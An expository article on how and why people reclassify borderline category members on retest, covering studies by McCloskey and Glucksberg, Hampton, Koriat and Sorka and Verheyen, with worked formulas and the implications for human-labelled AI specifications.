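# Why people classify the same borderline case differently on different occasions, and what this means for human-labelled specifications

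## Borderline cases and how to measure whether a person agrees with herself

People who sort the same things into categories twice, some weeks apart, often sort a few differently the second time. These changes are concentrated in particular items. Someone who calls both a chair and a rug furniture in March will almost certainly call the chair furniture again in April, but may leave out the rug, even though she has learned nothing new about rugs. Psychologists have studied this inconsistency since the 1970s using lists of everyday objects, foods and activities, and researchers who collect human labels for computer systems have found it in their own data.

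When people label the same case differently on different occasions, it matters because developers use their labels to specify how an AI system should behave. A labelled specification is a description of desired behaviour that rests wholly or partly on human judgments about example cases. If a labeller would judge a message harmful on Monday and harmless two weeks later, the label records only one of her two answers.

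### Vague words, borderline cases and typicality

A vague term, such as "furniture", "blue" or "harmful", has no agreed sharp limit to what it applies to. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) lists "bald", "tall", "chair" and "vegetable" as classical examples, and notes that there is arguably no precise height at which a man becomes tall. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts the precise claim that Mary has 11 siblings with the vague claim that she has many. Counting her siblings is enough to check the first claim, but can still leave one unsure about the second.

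A borderline case is an item that competent speakers hesitate to include in or exclude from a category even though they know the relevant facts. Rugs and televisions are borderline furniture, and a man of 180 cm is borderline tall. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* reports experiments in which people only just included sinks among kitchen utensils and only just excluded sponges.

Typicality is how good an example of a category people rate an item to be, usually on a numerical scale. For furniture, "chair" comes near the top of the scale, "bookends" in between and "cucumber" at the bottom. These items come from *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978), which tested American students. Typicality is different from membership, since a penguin is a poor example of a bird but is clearly a bird. However, most borderline cases have middling typicality, so researchers use the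 ratings to find them.

### Why missing facts are not the cause

Some hesitation comes from ignorance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she calculates his body mass index and then consults a weight-for-height chart. Each test may settle a case that the one before left open. The son is a borderline case in the strict sense only if no possible test would settle whether he is obese. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had this strict sense in mind in 1902 when he wrote that the uncertainty arises "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". For example, a shopper can know the size, weave, price and purpose of a rug and still not know whether to call it furniture.

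In *The Rumsfeld Effect*, Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) tested whether hesitating over how to classify a rug is like not knowing a fact. A person who doesn't know whether Adidas makes more shoes than Reebok should still not know next week. An "unsure" option lets her give the same answer both times, so it should make her answers more consistent. If hesitation over rugs were the same kind of ignorance, the option should make those answers more consistent too.

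Thirty-two students in London judged 150 statements, including 50 about general knowledge and 50 about category membership ("An olive is a fruit"), and judged them again a week later. Half of the students could answer only "true" or "false", while the other half could also say that they were not 100% sure. Consistency on general knowledge was 82% without the extra option and 90% with it, but on category statements it was 82% without and 81% with. Students who had been unsure gave that answer again about 80% of the time for general knowledge, but only about 50% of the time for category statements. In a larger experiment on categories alone, with 62 students and 132 items, the extra option again did not improve consistency (83.2% against 83.6%).

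Hampton and colleagues concede that they could not draw a representative sample of statements, but the pattern also appeared in two further experiments, one of which used a different response scale and a different statistic. They also expect exceptions, such as someone who has never heard of euglena, a single-celled organism, and so could be consistently unsure whether it is an animal.

Philosophers called epistemicists would still speak of ignorance. They hold that every vague word has a sharp boundary and that nobody can find out where it is. The experiments do not refute this view, because the ignorance is about the word, not the rug. But as Hampton and colleagues note, epistemicists still have to explain why people show no sign of being aware of what they supposedly do not know.

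### Disagreement, changed answers and contradictions

Borderline cases give rise to several kinds of conflict that are easily confused. Two people may disagree about whether an elevator is a vehicle, even if both understand the word. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (Verheyen and Storms, 2013) describes people who disagreed about whether a tomato is a vegetable after all of them had confirmed that they knew what the terms meant. One person may also change her own answer, counting the elevator as a vehicle this week but not the next. Or she may contradict herself in a single answer, saying that the elevator both is and is not a vehicle.

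None of these implies the others. A group can split evenly even if every member always repeats her own answer. A person can say yes to an item half the time and still reject the sentence "it is and it isn't" whenever she hears it. Contradictions have their own research literature, which includes Alxatib and Pelletier's experiments in *The Psychology of Vagueness*. A researcher can measure whether someone accepts a contradiction in a single session, but has to ask the same question twice to detect a changed answer.

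### The retest

The researcher lists items ranging from clear members of a category through borderline cases to clear nonmembers. In the first session, each participant marks every item yes or no, without knowing that she will see the list again. Some weeks later she gets the same items in a new random order, so that she cannot answer from an item's place on the page and no item has the same neighbours twice. The researcher then compares her two answers to each item and counts the changes.

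The interval between the two labellings has to be long enough for a person to forget her first answer, because otherwise she can repeat it from memory and look more consistent than she is. Researchers who annotate text, meaning they label it for computer systems, have often ignored this. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported intra-annotator agreement, which is how often an annotator repeats her own label. Fifteen of the 56 gave too little information to work out the interval, and most of the rest had repeated the items within the same session. Two papers had compared different intervals, one from minutes to days and the other from a week to a month. In both, annotators became less consistent as the interval grew.

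Fading memory would explain that result, but so would real changes of mind, since a longer gap gives people more time to learn something or revise their views. The two explanations are hard to separate, so a gap of one to four weeks is a compromise between letting memories fade and limiting real changes of mind. Hampton and colleagues also asked their participants afterwards whether they had tried to recall their earlier answers. Thirteen of the 32 said yes, and they were not significantly more consistent than the others. This is weak evidence that deliberate recall did not raise consistency, though a modest effect could go unnoticed in groups this small, and people also remember things without trying.

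The design depends on the clear items because changed answers on them show how often people merely slip. Nobody seriously doubts that an apple is a fruit, so a person who denies it has ticked the wrong box or stopped paying attention. Suppose a participant slips on 2% of her answers. She will then appear to change her mind about 4% of the time on items about which she has a fixed view, because the slip can fall in either session. If answers to the borderline items on the same list change 30% of the time, slips cannot be the main reason.

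### Counting the changes

The reclassification rate is the share of items that the same person answers differently on the second occasion. For example, in the larger experiment by Hampton and colleagues, all pairs of answers from the students who could answer only yes or no divide as follows, with the two cells for changed answers calculated by subtraction.

| | Second answer yes | Second answer no |
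|---|---|---|
| First answer yes | 44.7% | 7.4% |
| First answer no | 9.4% | 38.5% |

The students repeated themselves on 83.2% of occasions, so the reclassification rate is 16.8%.

A nonmodal response is an answer that differs from the majority's answer to the same item. If 12 of 20 people call a rug furniture and 8 do not, 40% of the responses are nonmodal. This percentage measures disagreement between people and requires only one session. All 20 could repeat their answers a month later, which would make the reclassification rate for the rug zero.

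Raw agreement can flatter a person who gives one answer nearly all the time. An annotator who marks 95% of messages as harmless, choosing them at random, will repeat her own label on 90.5% of messages without having read any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement observed with the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often the person uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

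A kappa of 1 means the annotator repeated every label, and 0 means she repeated no more than chance would produce, which is what the random annotator would score. In the table above, chance agreement is about 50%, so kappa is (0.832 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or roughly 0.66.

### What chance alone predicts

Suppose that a person says yes to a certain item with a fixed probability p, and that her second answer does not depend on her first. She can change in two ways. The probability of yes followed by no is p(1 − p), and the probability of no followed by yes is (1 − p)p. Together they give

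probability of a changed answer = 2p(1 − p).

Hampton and colleagues use the same rule in its mirror form: the probability of a repeated answer is p² + (1 − p)².

| Probability of saying yes (p) | Expected rate of change |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 32% |
| 0.7 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% |

A person who says yes nine times in ten still changes her answer on almost one retest in five. The expected rate can't exceed 50% while p stays the same, so if more than half of the answers to an item change, and by more than chance would explain, p has changed between the sessions, perhaps because of something in the news. Memory lowers the rate below the formula's value, because people who remember their first answer tend to repeat it.

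The p in the formula belongs to one person, and the share of a group that says yes is no substitute for it. Chess as a sport shows how far apart the two can be. In the yes-or-no group, 58% of answers were that chess is not a sport. If each student had privately been in two minds to that same degree, about 49% of them would have changed their answer at the retest. Only 17% did. Most of them evidently had a settled opinion about chess, and the opinions differed. In general, for a group whose members have different probabilities,

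average rate of change = 2m(1 − m) − 2V,

where m is the average of their probabilities and V is the variance, a measure of how widely the probabilities spread from person to person. The more a split reflects settled differences between people, the larger V is and the fewer answers change.

An overall rate is ambiguous in a similar way. A reclassification rate of 16.8% could mean that people had about a 91% chance of giving one answer and a 9% chance of giving the other on every item, or that they chose between the two answers at random on about a third of the items and were fully consistent on the rest. To tell these apart, a researcher needs the rate for each item, or more than two sessions.

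### Why rates from different studies do not compare

A hypothetical participant gives her usual answer with probability 0.99 on clear items and 0.8 on borderline ones. By the formula, she changes her answer on 2% of the clear items and 32% of the borderline ones. She then classifies two different lists of 100 items.

| | Clear items | Borderline items | Expected changes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
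| List A | 80 | 20 | 8% | 0.84 |
| List B | 20 | 80 | 26% | 0.48 |

She has the same habits on both lists, but she looks three times as erratic on list B. Kappa does not correct for this, because it adjusts for how often she uses each answer but not for how difficult the items are. The values here assume that she says yes and no about equally often.

Real studies differ in this way. In the larger experiment by Hampton and colleagues, 68% of the items lay in the intermediate range, and 16.8% of answers changed after two weeks. Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and when they retested annotators after the same interval, about 26% of the labels changed. The selection of items could account for the gap, so these results do not show that people are less consistent when labelling text than when sorting household objects.

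The number of answer options also affects how often people repeat an answer. Half of the possible pairs of answers match when there are two options, but only three of nine match when there are three. Students who could answer "maybe" as well as yes or no gave the same response 74% of the time, compared with 83% for those who could answer only yes or no. The difference disappeared when Hampton and colleagues merged the three answers into two. Two of the four tasks that Abercrombie and colleagues set had three labels. Comparing the two studies fairly would require the same items and answer options in both, or at least separate rates for items of similar typicality.

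## How often people reclassify everyday items

In the retest on which most later studies are modelled, McCloskey and Glucksberg asked 30 Princeton students whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, then asked them again about a month later. The 18 categories, with 30 items each, included birds, diseases, sports, ships and weather phenomena. A separate group of 24 students rated the typicality of the same items on a scale that ran up to 10, so giving a rating could not influence anyone's yes-or-no answers.

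Another ten students looked for items that only partly overlapped with their category. Some knives are weapons and others are not, for example, so a person who thinks of a dagger in March and a butter knife in April may change her answer even if she has no doubts about the word "weapon". McCloskey and Glucksberg left an item out of their published list if even one of the ten students thought the overlap was partial, which reduced the list to 492 items. Only ten carpenter's tools remained, presumably because other trades use the rest.

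According to the summary in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019), 17% of the answers differed from the most common answer, and 12% changed between the sessions, or roughly 60 per student. Later retests gave similar results. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) found that 10% of answers changed, and Verheyen and colleagues found that 16% changed for ordinary categories and 19% for improvised ones, such as things to rescue from a burning house. Koriat and Sorka (2015) cite six papers from 1978 to 2009 on inconsistency between people and within the same person.

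### Which items people change their minds about

The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers when asked again. They disagreed about bookends, and many of them changed their answers about borderline items like these.

Disagreement grows as typicality falls towards the middle of the scale, but not smoothly. In one of the 18 categories, only 2% or 3% of answers differed from the majority for each of the three items rated above 9. For the twelve items rated between 6.4 and 8.3, the figure ranged from 13% to 47%. A narrow majority judged that an item rated 8.04 was not in the category, while 63% judged that an item rated 6.42 was.

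Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed these data to see how well typicality predicts membership. Of the 482 items he kept, 324 had between 5% and 95% yes answers. Typicality and the share of yes answers correlated at 0.89 across all 482 items, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. However, items rated between 5 and 6 for typicality as fish had anywhere from 20% to 90% yes answers. Students counted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than their typicality predicted, and counted tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. A researcher who picks a single item for its middling typicality may therefore pick one that few people hesitate to classify.

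The items the group disagreed on were also the ones that individuals tended to reclassify. *Studies on Person Perception (2)* found the same link when participants classified their colleagues, strangers and some natural objects twice, a week apart. Categories of people seemed even fuzzier than categories of objects. However, people often lack relevant facts about a colleague and may learn new ones within a week, so classifying colleagues is a less clean test of vagueness than classifying household objects.

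Almost every item is reclassified by someone. In the 2019 retest, sixty Belgian students judged 132 items twice, and all of them repeated their answers on only eight: goldfish, trout, skiing, swimming, tennis, axe, hammer, and people as something to rescue from a fire. Some of the other 124 may have been clear cases that someone answered wrongly by accident. If each answer has a 1% chance of being a slip, about 70% of clear items will show at least one change among sixty people. The share of people who change their answer is therefore more informative than whether anyone does.

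### Do the changes prove that categories are fuzzy?

McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear boundary between members and nonmembers. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. An item has a grade of membership in a fuzzy set, from 0 to 1, whereas it is either in or out of an ordinary set. For example, a man's grade of membership in the set of tall people might be 0 at 5 feet, 0.7 at 5 feet 8 inches, and 1 at 6 feet 2 inches.

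Researchers can infer these grades from yes-or-no answers only by assuming that the chance of a yes equals the grade, so that an item with 70% yes answers belongs to the category to degree 0.7. But the same answers could also come from a category with a sharp boundary.

Suppose an item counts as furniture if it scores above 5 on a scale of resemblance to furniture. People's impression of an item's score varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. They call the item furniture whenever their impression is above 5.

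| True position of the item | Chance of a yes | Expected rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 84% | 27% |
| 7 | 98% | 4% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

The rates of change below 5 mirror those above it. People answer consistently at both ends and change their answers in the middle, as the Princeton students did, even though every item in this example is either fully a member or not a member at all.

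People are also slower and less confident when they classify borderline items, according to research that Verheyen and colleagues cite. This doesn't settle the matter either, because we would expect people to hesitate whether the category has a sharp boundary that is hard to locate or a region of intermediate membership.

The results do rule out the simpler view that everyone has a fixed rule for each category and applies it without error. Hampton points out that if people merely disagreed about the correct rule, each person would still give the same answer a few weeks later. He thinks that membership really is graded, and that anyone who believes in rules must explain why people disagree with each other and change their own answers.

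Such an explanation is possible for some biological categories. Hampton asked 20 students in Chicago to mark items that were members "only technically speaking", and items that were technically not members although they might loosely go by the category name. For tadpole, shark, lamprey, stingray and seahorse, some students said the animal was only technically a fish and others said it was technically not one. Hampton suggests that they may have used these answers simply to signal a borderline case. They may also have believed that a technical rule existed without knowing enough to apply it consistently. If so, the category could have a sharp boundary that the students were unsure of.

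This explanation is harder to apply to furniture, because there is no science of furniture that a student could have half forgotten. In experiments by Hampton and colleagues, letting people answer "unsure" also did not make them more consistent about category membership. A defender of sharp boundaries would have to say that people's impressions vary without their noticing. A retest alone cannot rule this out, because it records only people's answers.

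### The same problem with a measurable property

Hersh and Caramazza (1976), in *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*, tested phrases that depend on a single measurable quantity, size. They showed 19 students at Johns Hopkins University twelve black squares, with sides from 4 to 48 inches, for one second each. The students decided whether phrases such as "small", "not large" and "very very small" applied. They judged every combination of square and phrase twice in a 50-minute session.

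As the squares grew, the share of people who called them "large" rose gradually. Hersh and Caramazza interpreted this share as the square's grade of membership. But a gradual curve for a group does not show that any member changes their answer about the same square. If one student calls everything above 16 inches large, another everything above 20 inches and a third everything above 24 inches, their combined answers also rise step by step.

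For this reason, Hersh and Caramazza tested four other students individually. Each student judged every combination ten times over five sessions on different days. The individual curves were gradual too. However, the score for each square combined the yes or no with a confidence rating from 1 to 5, so a confident yes counted as 1, a confident no as 0, and a guess as about a half. A student who said yes to a middle-sized square all ten times, but always with little confidence, would get an intermediate score without ever changing her answer. The curves are therefore evidence of graded confidence, and the published results do not include a reclassification rate.

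Three of the four students responded much like the group. The fourth treated the phrases as overlapping bands instead of nested ones. For this student, a square that fitted "very very small" perfectly was only marginally "small", with a score of 0.56. The student's answers were orderly, so a different understanding of the phrases explains them better than carelessness does.

Hersh and Caramazza concede in a footnote that their results are also predicted by a model in which the meaning of "large" stays constant and the apparent size of a square varies. They consider the choice between the two models mostly a matter of theoretical perspective. Errors of perception are quite plausible, since each slide appeared for only one second. So even with exact measurements of every square, the gradual curves did not show whether the word or people's judgment of size was imprecise.

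### Agreeing with oneself and agreeing with others

*When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* (Hampton and Passanisi, 2016) compares inconsistency within one person with disagreement between people for two kinds of judgment. Students in Sicily rated how typical twelve items were of each of six categories, including insects, sports and tools, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated how important various features were for deciding whether something belonged to the category. Two weeks later they repeated both tasks with the items in reverse order.

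Of the 27 students who returned, Hampton and Passanisi excluded two who seemed not to have engaged with the task and five whom they suspected of copying because their answers were so alike. Including those five hardly changed the typicality results. A further study with 23 students used rankings from 1 to 12, so that people who used the rating scale differently would not appear to disagree.

Hampton and Passanisi also report older results by two other psychologists. In 1984 Bellezza asked people to give examples of categories on two occasions a week apart, and in another study asked them to give definitions twice. Barsalou compared typicality judgments in 1987. In the table, a value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

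| Task | Same person, two occasions | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Producing examples (Bellezza) | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Producing definitions (Bellezza) | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Judging typicality (Barsalou) | about 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Rating typicality (Hampton and Passanisi) | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Ranking typicality (Hampton and Passanisi) | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Rating importance of features (Hampton and Passanisi) | 0.60 | 0.32 |
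| Ranking importance of features (Hampton and Passanisi) | 0.57 | 0.32 |

In every row, people agree with themselves more than with others. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because the choice of items affects the scores. In the ranking study, the list for each category included a very typical item and a clear nonmember. Almost everyone agreed on these, which raised both typicality scores. In the rating study, nearly all the listed sciences were highly typical, so the students had only small differences to agree about, and the scores for that category fell to 0.42 and 0.11.

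Barsalou's work also shows how averages can hide instability. The average typicality ratings of a group are very reliable, with a coefficient above 0.9, even though two individual raters agree only modestly. This is what one would expect from averaging. If n raters correlate with each other at r on average, the reliability of their mean is

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 20 raters and an average correlation of 0.37 between them, as in Hampton and Passanisi's rating study, the averaged ratings have a reliability of 0.92. A researcher who looks only at the averages could easily conclude that everyone has the same stable view of which items are typical.

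### How much of the disagreement is stable

These results lie between settled differences of opinion and pure wavering, so some of the disagreement between people is stable and some is not.

A rough estimate of the proportions is possible. For two sets of ratings with the same spread, the average squared difference is proportional to 1 minus their correlation. Dividing the figure for one person on two occasions by the figure for two people gives the share of their disagreement that each would also have had with herself:

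unstable share = (1 − agreement with oneself) / (1 − agreement with others).

For the Sicilian students' typicality ratings, this share is 0.38 / 0.63, or about 60%. It is 56% for the typicality rankings, and 59% and 63% for the two tasks about features. Barsalou's figures give a lower share, between 29% and 50%, depending on the value used for agreement between people.

The same reasoning applies to the yes-or-no answers at Princeton, although the overall rates only put limits on the share. If a proportion p of the group says yes to an item, the rule 2p(1 − p) also gives the chance that two people picked at random disagree about it.

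Overall, 17% of answers were nonmodal, so two people disagree on between 17% and 28% of the items. The figure is 17% if the group was evenly split on about a third of the items and unanimous on the rest, and 28% if every item was equally contentious. Dividing the 12% of answers that changed by these figures gives an unstable share between about 43% and 71%. Many of the items were clear, so the 28% estimate of disagreement and the resulting 43% estimate of the unstable share are unrealistic.

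Roughly half of the disagreement between people, and perhaps more, therefore seems to arise because the same person can classify an item differently on different occasions. This estimate comes from summary figures. It would be too low if people remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, and too high if some of the changed answers were slips or real changes of opinion.

The stable part is also specific to each category. Hampton and Passanisi found that students who gave similar typicality ratings in the first session tended to be similar again in the second, with an average correlation of 0.28 within the same category and 0.04 between different categories. A general habit, such as careful reading or a liking for high numbers, would have produced similarities across categories too. The students seem to have had lasting personal views about what makes a typical fish or a typical tool.

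These views did not match what the students said about features, such as how much skill or physical effort matters in a sport. Pairs of students who gave similar typicality ratings, for example by both rating darts and billiards as typical sports, were no more alike in their feature ratings than one would expect from the similarities between unrelated categories (0.07 against 0.09). Two further samples also showed no connection, and in the ranking study the difference was small and not statistically significant (0.15 against 0.05). Asking people which features matter to them may therefore be a poor way to find out which standard they apply when they judge examples.

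## Why the answer changes: shifting thresholds and shifting criteria

The usual explanation for changed answers is that people apply a category word when an item has enough of the relevant property, and that the amount they require, their threshold, varies. Someone deciding whether bookends are furniture, for example, judges how much they resemble furniture and says yes if the resemblance exceeds her threshold. A month later she may say no because the bookends seem slightly less like furniture to her or because her threshold has risen slightly.

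A person may also change her criterion, the property she uses to decide membership. She may call chess a sport in March because it is competitive, then deny that it is one in April because it is not strenuous. Researchers call variation in the threshold "degree vagueness" and variation in the criterion "criterial vagueness". According to Verheyen and colleagues, researchers generally accept that both cause disagreement between people, but have tended to explain one person's changed answers by shifts in the threshold alone.

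### How a threshold produces changed answers

Because a person's impressions and standards vary, a threshold model gives only the probability that she says yes:

probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − t)))

Here s is the strength of the item (how much of the relevant property it has), t is the person's threshold, and e is the constant, about 2.718. The result is an S-shaped curve. The probability is close to 0 for items far below the threshold, 0.5 for an item exactly at the threshold, and close to 1 for items far above it. The number a sets how steeply the curve rises.

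Suppose that a is 1 and a woman's threshold for furniture is 5. A chair has a strength of 9 and a rug 5.5. The last column shows her answers if she becomes stricter and her threshold rises to 6.

| | Chance of a yes, threshold 5 | Expected rate of change, threshold 5 | Chance of a yes, threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 98% | 4% | 95% |
| Rug | 62% | 47% | 38% |

She nearly always calls the chair furniture, even with the higher threshold. Her answer about the rug changes on almost half of retests even when her threshold stays at its usual 5. The higher threshold turns her likely yes about the rug into a likely no. She would be more consistent if the curve were steeper. If a were 3, she would call the rug furniture 82% of the time and change her answer on 30% of retests.

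The formula uses only the difference between strength and threshold, so we cannot tell from her answers about the rug whether her impression of the rug varies or her threshold does. Her answers about other items can help distinguish the two, because a stricter threshold affects all of them.

### The curve in the Princeton data

Hampton looked for this S-shape in the answers that McCloskey and Glucksberg had collected at Princeton, using typicality as his measure of strength. He found it, although many items lay some way above or below the curve. The categories also reached 50% yes answers at different points on the typicality scale. He thought this was probably because some lists contained more real members than others, which affected how people used the scale. After correcting the ratings for this, he obtained the equation

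z = −2.91 + 0.57 × corrected typicality,

where z is a position on the normal distribution, which converts into a percentage of yes answers.

| Corrected typicality | Predicted yes answers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 7 | 86% |
| 9 | 99% |

The equation accounted for about 86% of the variance in the share of yes answers. Some of these shares were easy to predict, because the lists included items that almost everyone rejects, such as "car" as an animal. Hampton therefore repeated the comparison for the 324 items with between 5% and 95% yes answers. Predicted and observed shares still correlated at 0.85.

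The curve describes the group, and an individual's curve is probably steeper. The fitted curve has a standard deviation of about 1.75 typicality points, which combines lasting differences between students with variation within each student. If each source contributed half the variance, a student with an average threshold would say yes to an item rated 7 about 94% of the time, rather than the group's 86%. She would change her answer on 12% of retests, rather than the 24% suggested by the group percentage.

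Thirty-six items departed clearly from the curve. Besides the whales and tomatoes mentioned earlier, they included unfamiliar things such as sampans, hydras and sea anemones. People gave these low typicality ratings but often accepted them as members, perhaps because the category was all they knew about them. Other items were strongly associated with the category without being the right kind of thing, such as orange juice with fruit, fever with disease and autumn with weather. The association seems to have raised their typicality ratings more than their share of yes answers. People called stoves, refrigerators and sewing machines furniture less often than their ratings predicted, and Hampton suspected that students preferred to class them as appliances.

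He tested these explanations by asking the 20 students in Chicago which items were unfamiliar, which were only parts or associated properties, and which belonged better in another category. Unfamiliarity and association both improved the predictions, as did the "technically speaking" answers described earlier. Together they raised the correlation for the borderline items to 0.90. Whether an item belonged better in another category mattered only for artefacts.

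Hampton concludes that similarity explains most classification, if we allow for typicality ratings being an imperfect measure of it. He acknowledges that he devised his explanations for the exceptions after seeing them, so he may be explaining random noise. The biological exceptions are also harder to attribute to imperfect ratings alone, because students gave more weight to an animal's underlying nature when they classified it than when they rated its typicality. They seem to have used different properties for the two tasks.

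### Where the variation comes from

For words such as "tall", "loud" and "expensive", a person's answer may vary because their impression of the height, volume or price varies. One account, which goes back to remarks by the French mathematician Émile Borel, is that people compare an imprecise impression with a personal threshold. Suppose a person's impressions of height vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 3 cm. She calls a man tall if he seems taller than 180 cm, and clearly tall if he seems taller than 186 cm.

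| True height | Chance of "tall" | Chance of "clearly tall" |
|---|---|---|
| 180 cm | 50% | 2% |
| 183 cm | 84% | 16% |
| 186 cm | 98% | 50% |

Adding "clearly" settles the case of the 180 cm man but makes the 186 cm man borderline, because the word raises the threshold without making her impressions any more precise.

Exact figures may not remove the variation either. People take longer to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are close in value, which suggests that their impressions of exact numbers are also somewhat imprecise. A shopper who reads the same price twice could therefore find it expensive one time and not the other.

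Membership in most everyday categories doesn't depend on a single magnitude like height. Koriat and Sorka (2015), in *The construction of categorization judgments*, propose that people decide each time using the few considerations that come to mind. Someone asked whether an olive is a fruit may picture it next to an apple, then think of a prune, then remember that people don't usually put olives in fruit salad. If asked again a few days later, she may think of other things and give the opposite answer. Koriat and Sorka asked nine people what came to mind when deciding whether an egg is an animal. Their reasons for saying yes included that eggs contain DNA and that strict vegans don't eat them. Their reasons for saying no included that eggs cannot breathe and that Jewish dietary law does not treat them as meat.

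In the version Koriat and Sorka simulated, a person draws up to seven considerations and follows the majority, stopping early if three in a row agree. The table leaves out the early stop, so she always draws seven.

| Considerations that favour yes | Chance of a yes | Expected rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 61% | 48% |
| 70% | 87% | 22% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 0.5% |

This resembles the threshold model, with the share of favourable considerations as the item's strength and one half as the threshold. Answers vary because each one draws on so few considerations. If a person drew on 21, she would change her answer on only about 5% of retests for an item in the middle row.

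The model also predicts how confident people will be. If 70% of the available considerations favour "yes", at least six in a sample of seven will favour "yes" about a third of the time, and at least six will favour "no" less than once in 200 times. So a person who answers "no" has usually found the considerations almost evenly balanced, and should feel less sure than when she answers "yes".

To test this, 33 students in Haifa classified 100 items seven times, four times in one session and three times a week later. They repeated their first answer 89% of the time. When a student's answers to an item varied, confidence averaged 74 out of 100 for the more frequent answer and 63 for the rarer one. Thirty of the 33 students showed this difference.

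A plain threshold model makes the same prediction if people feel less sure about items close to their threshold, because an item that usually lies above the threshold will mostly fall only just below it when it does fall below. The confidence ratings therefore support the idea that the evidence people weigh varies, but they do not specifically support the idea that people sample separate considerations.

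Koriat and Sorka also assume that people with the same background draw on largely the same considerations. Consistent with this, individuals tended to change their answers on the same items that divided the group, with a correlation of 0.81. However, if people differed only in which considerations came to mind, two students would disagree no more often than one student disagreed with herself. On average, 79% of students gave the majority answer to an item in the first round, so two students must have disagreed on between about 21% and 33% of the items. A single student changed her first answer only 11% of the time. Memory probably explains some of this gap, because four of the rounds were on the same day, but lasting differences between people, like those in the previous section, could also contribute.

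In another experiment, Koriat and Sorka tried to influence which considerations came to mind. Thirty-six students classified ten borderline items twice, each time after reading a short description of an everyday situation and imagining themselves in it. One description was neutral, and the other was written to encourage the less common answer. Students gave that answer 42% of the time after the neutral description and 64% after the other. The majority answer changed on whether dancing and fishing are sports and whether architecture is a science.

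The students' confidence changed with their answers. After the neutral descriptions, they were more confident in the usual answer (80 against 72), but after the other descriptions they were more confident in the less common answer (83 against 72). These results show that a person can be just as sure after a change of perspective as before it. They do not measure how often people's considerations shift on their own between two ordinary sessions, because Koriat and Sorka had told the students to answer according to the situation.

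### A change of criterion

In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted new criteria for planets, and Pluto no longer qualified because it has not cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Its classification changed because astronomers had added a requirement, not because Pluto had changed or because they had become stricter about a property they were already using.

An individual can do something similar without saying so or even noticing. Suppose a person scores activities for competition and effort, and calls an activity a sport if the weighted average of its scores is above 5. In March she weights competition at 70% and effort at 30%, and in April she reverses the weights.

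| | Competition | Effort | Score in March | Score in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Hiking | 1 | 8 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Tennis | 9 | 8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Chess stops being a sport, hiking becomes one, and tennis remains one because it scores highly on both criteria. Tennis was one of the eight items on which no student changed their answer in the retest by Verheyen and colleagues. Hampton's view of similarity also allows for such changes, since he thinks perspective and context may affect how people weight features.

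Verheyen and colleagues designed their retest to find out whether people's criteria change. They inferred the criteria from the students' classifications because asking the students directly might not have helped. In the studies by Hampton and Passanisi, people's statements about features poorly matched their judgments of examples.

They used three ordinary categories (fish, sports and tools) and three ad hoc categories, which people put together for a particular purpose (things to save from a fire, ways of travelling from Brussels to London, and hunting weapons). Each ordinary category had 24 items and each ad hoc category had 20. Most items were borderline, but each list also had some clear members and nonmembers. Of the 65 students invited, 60 completed both sessions, which were about a month apart. They saw the items in a random order.

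The reclassification rates given earlier, 16% for the ordinary categories and 19% for the ad hoc ones, did not differ significantly. Both are slightly higher than they would be if only yes-or-no reversals were counted, because they include changes to or from "unknown", an option for students who did not recognise an item or could not tell which meaning was intended.

### How the mixture model finds criteria

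A mixture model sorts people into groups that are not known in advance. In earlier studies of the same six categories, researchers had used such a model and found two groups of people for each category. Verheyen and colleagues again looked for two groups, and combined the new answers with those of about 250 people from the earlier studies to make the estimates more reliable.

Each group has its own list of item strengths. Members of one group might accept chess and darts more often than hiking, while members of the other do the reverse. The first group presumably cares more about competition and the second about effort. Each person also has her own threshold, and the higher it is, the more popular an item must be in her group for her to accept it. Within a group, the probability of a yes follows an S-shaped curve like the one above.

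The model uses all of a person's answers to calculate the probability that she belongs to each group, and Verheyen and colleagues assigned her to the more probable one. They entered each student's two sessions as if they came from different people, so her first assignment had no direct influence on her second. If her group differed between the sessions, they concluded that she had changed her criterion.

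The table shows how many students changed at least one answer in each category, and how many of these switched groups.

| Category | Changed an answer | Switched groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 53 | 9 |
| Sports | 59 | 14 |
| Tools | 60 | 17 |
| Things to rescue | 54 | 11 |
| Means of transport | 59 | 7 |
| Hunting weapons | 59 | 9 |

Overall, 73% of the students switched groups for at least one category. Verheyen and colleagues suggest that people know several meanings of an ordinary word, such as fish as a kind of animal and fish as seafood, and do not always retrieve the same one. With ad hoc categories, people may have competing goals, so a traveller to London may think of speed on one occasion and comfort on another. The researchers expected more switches for ad hoc categories but found slightly fewer, although again the difference was not significant.

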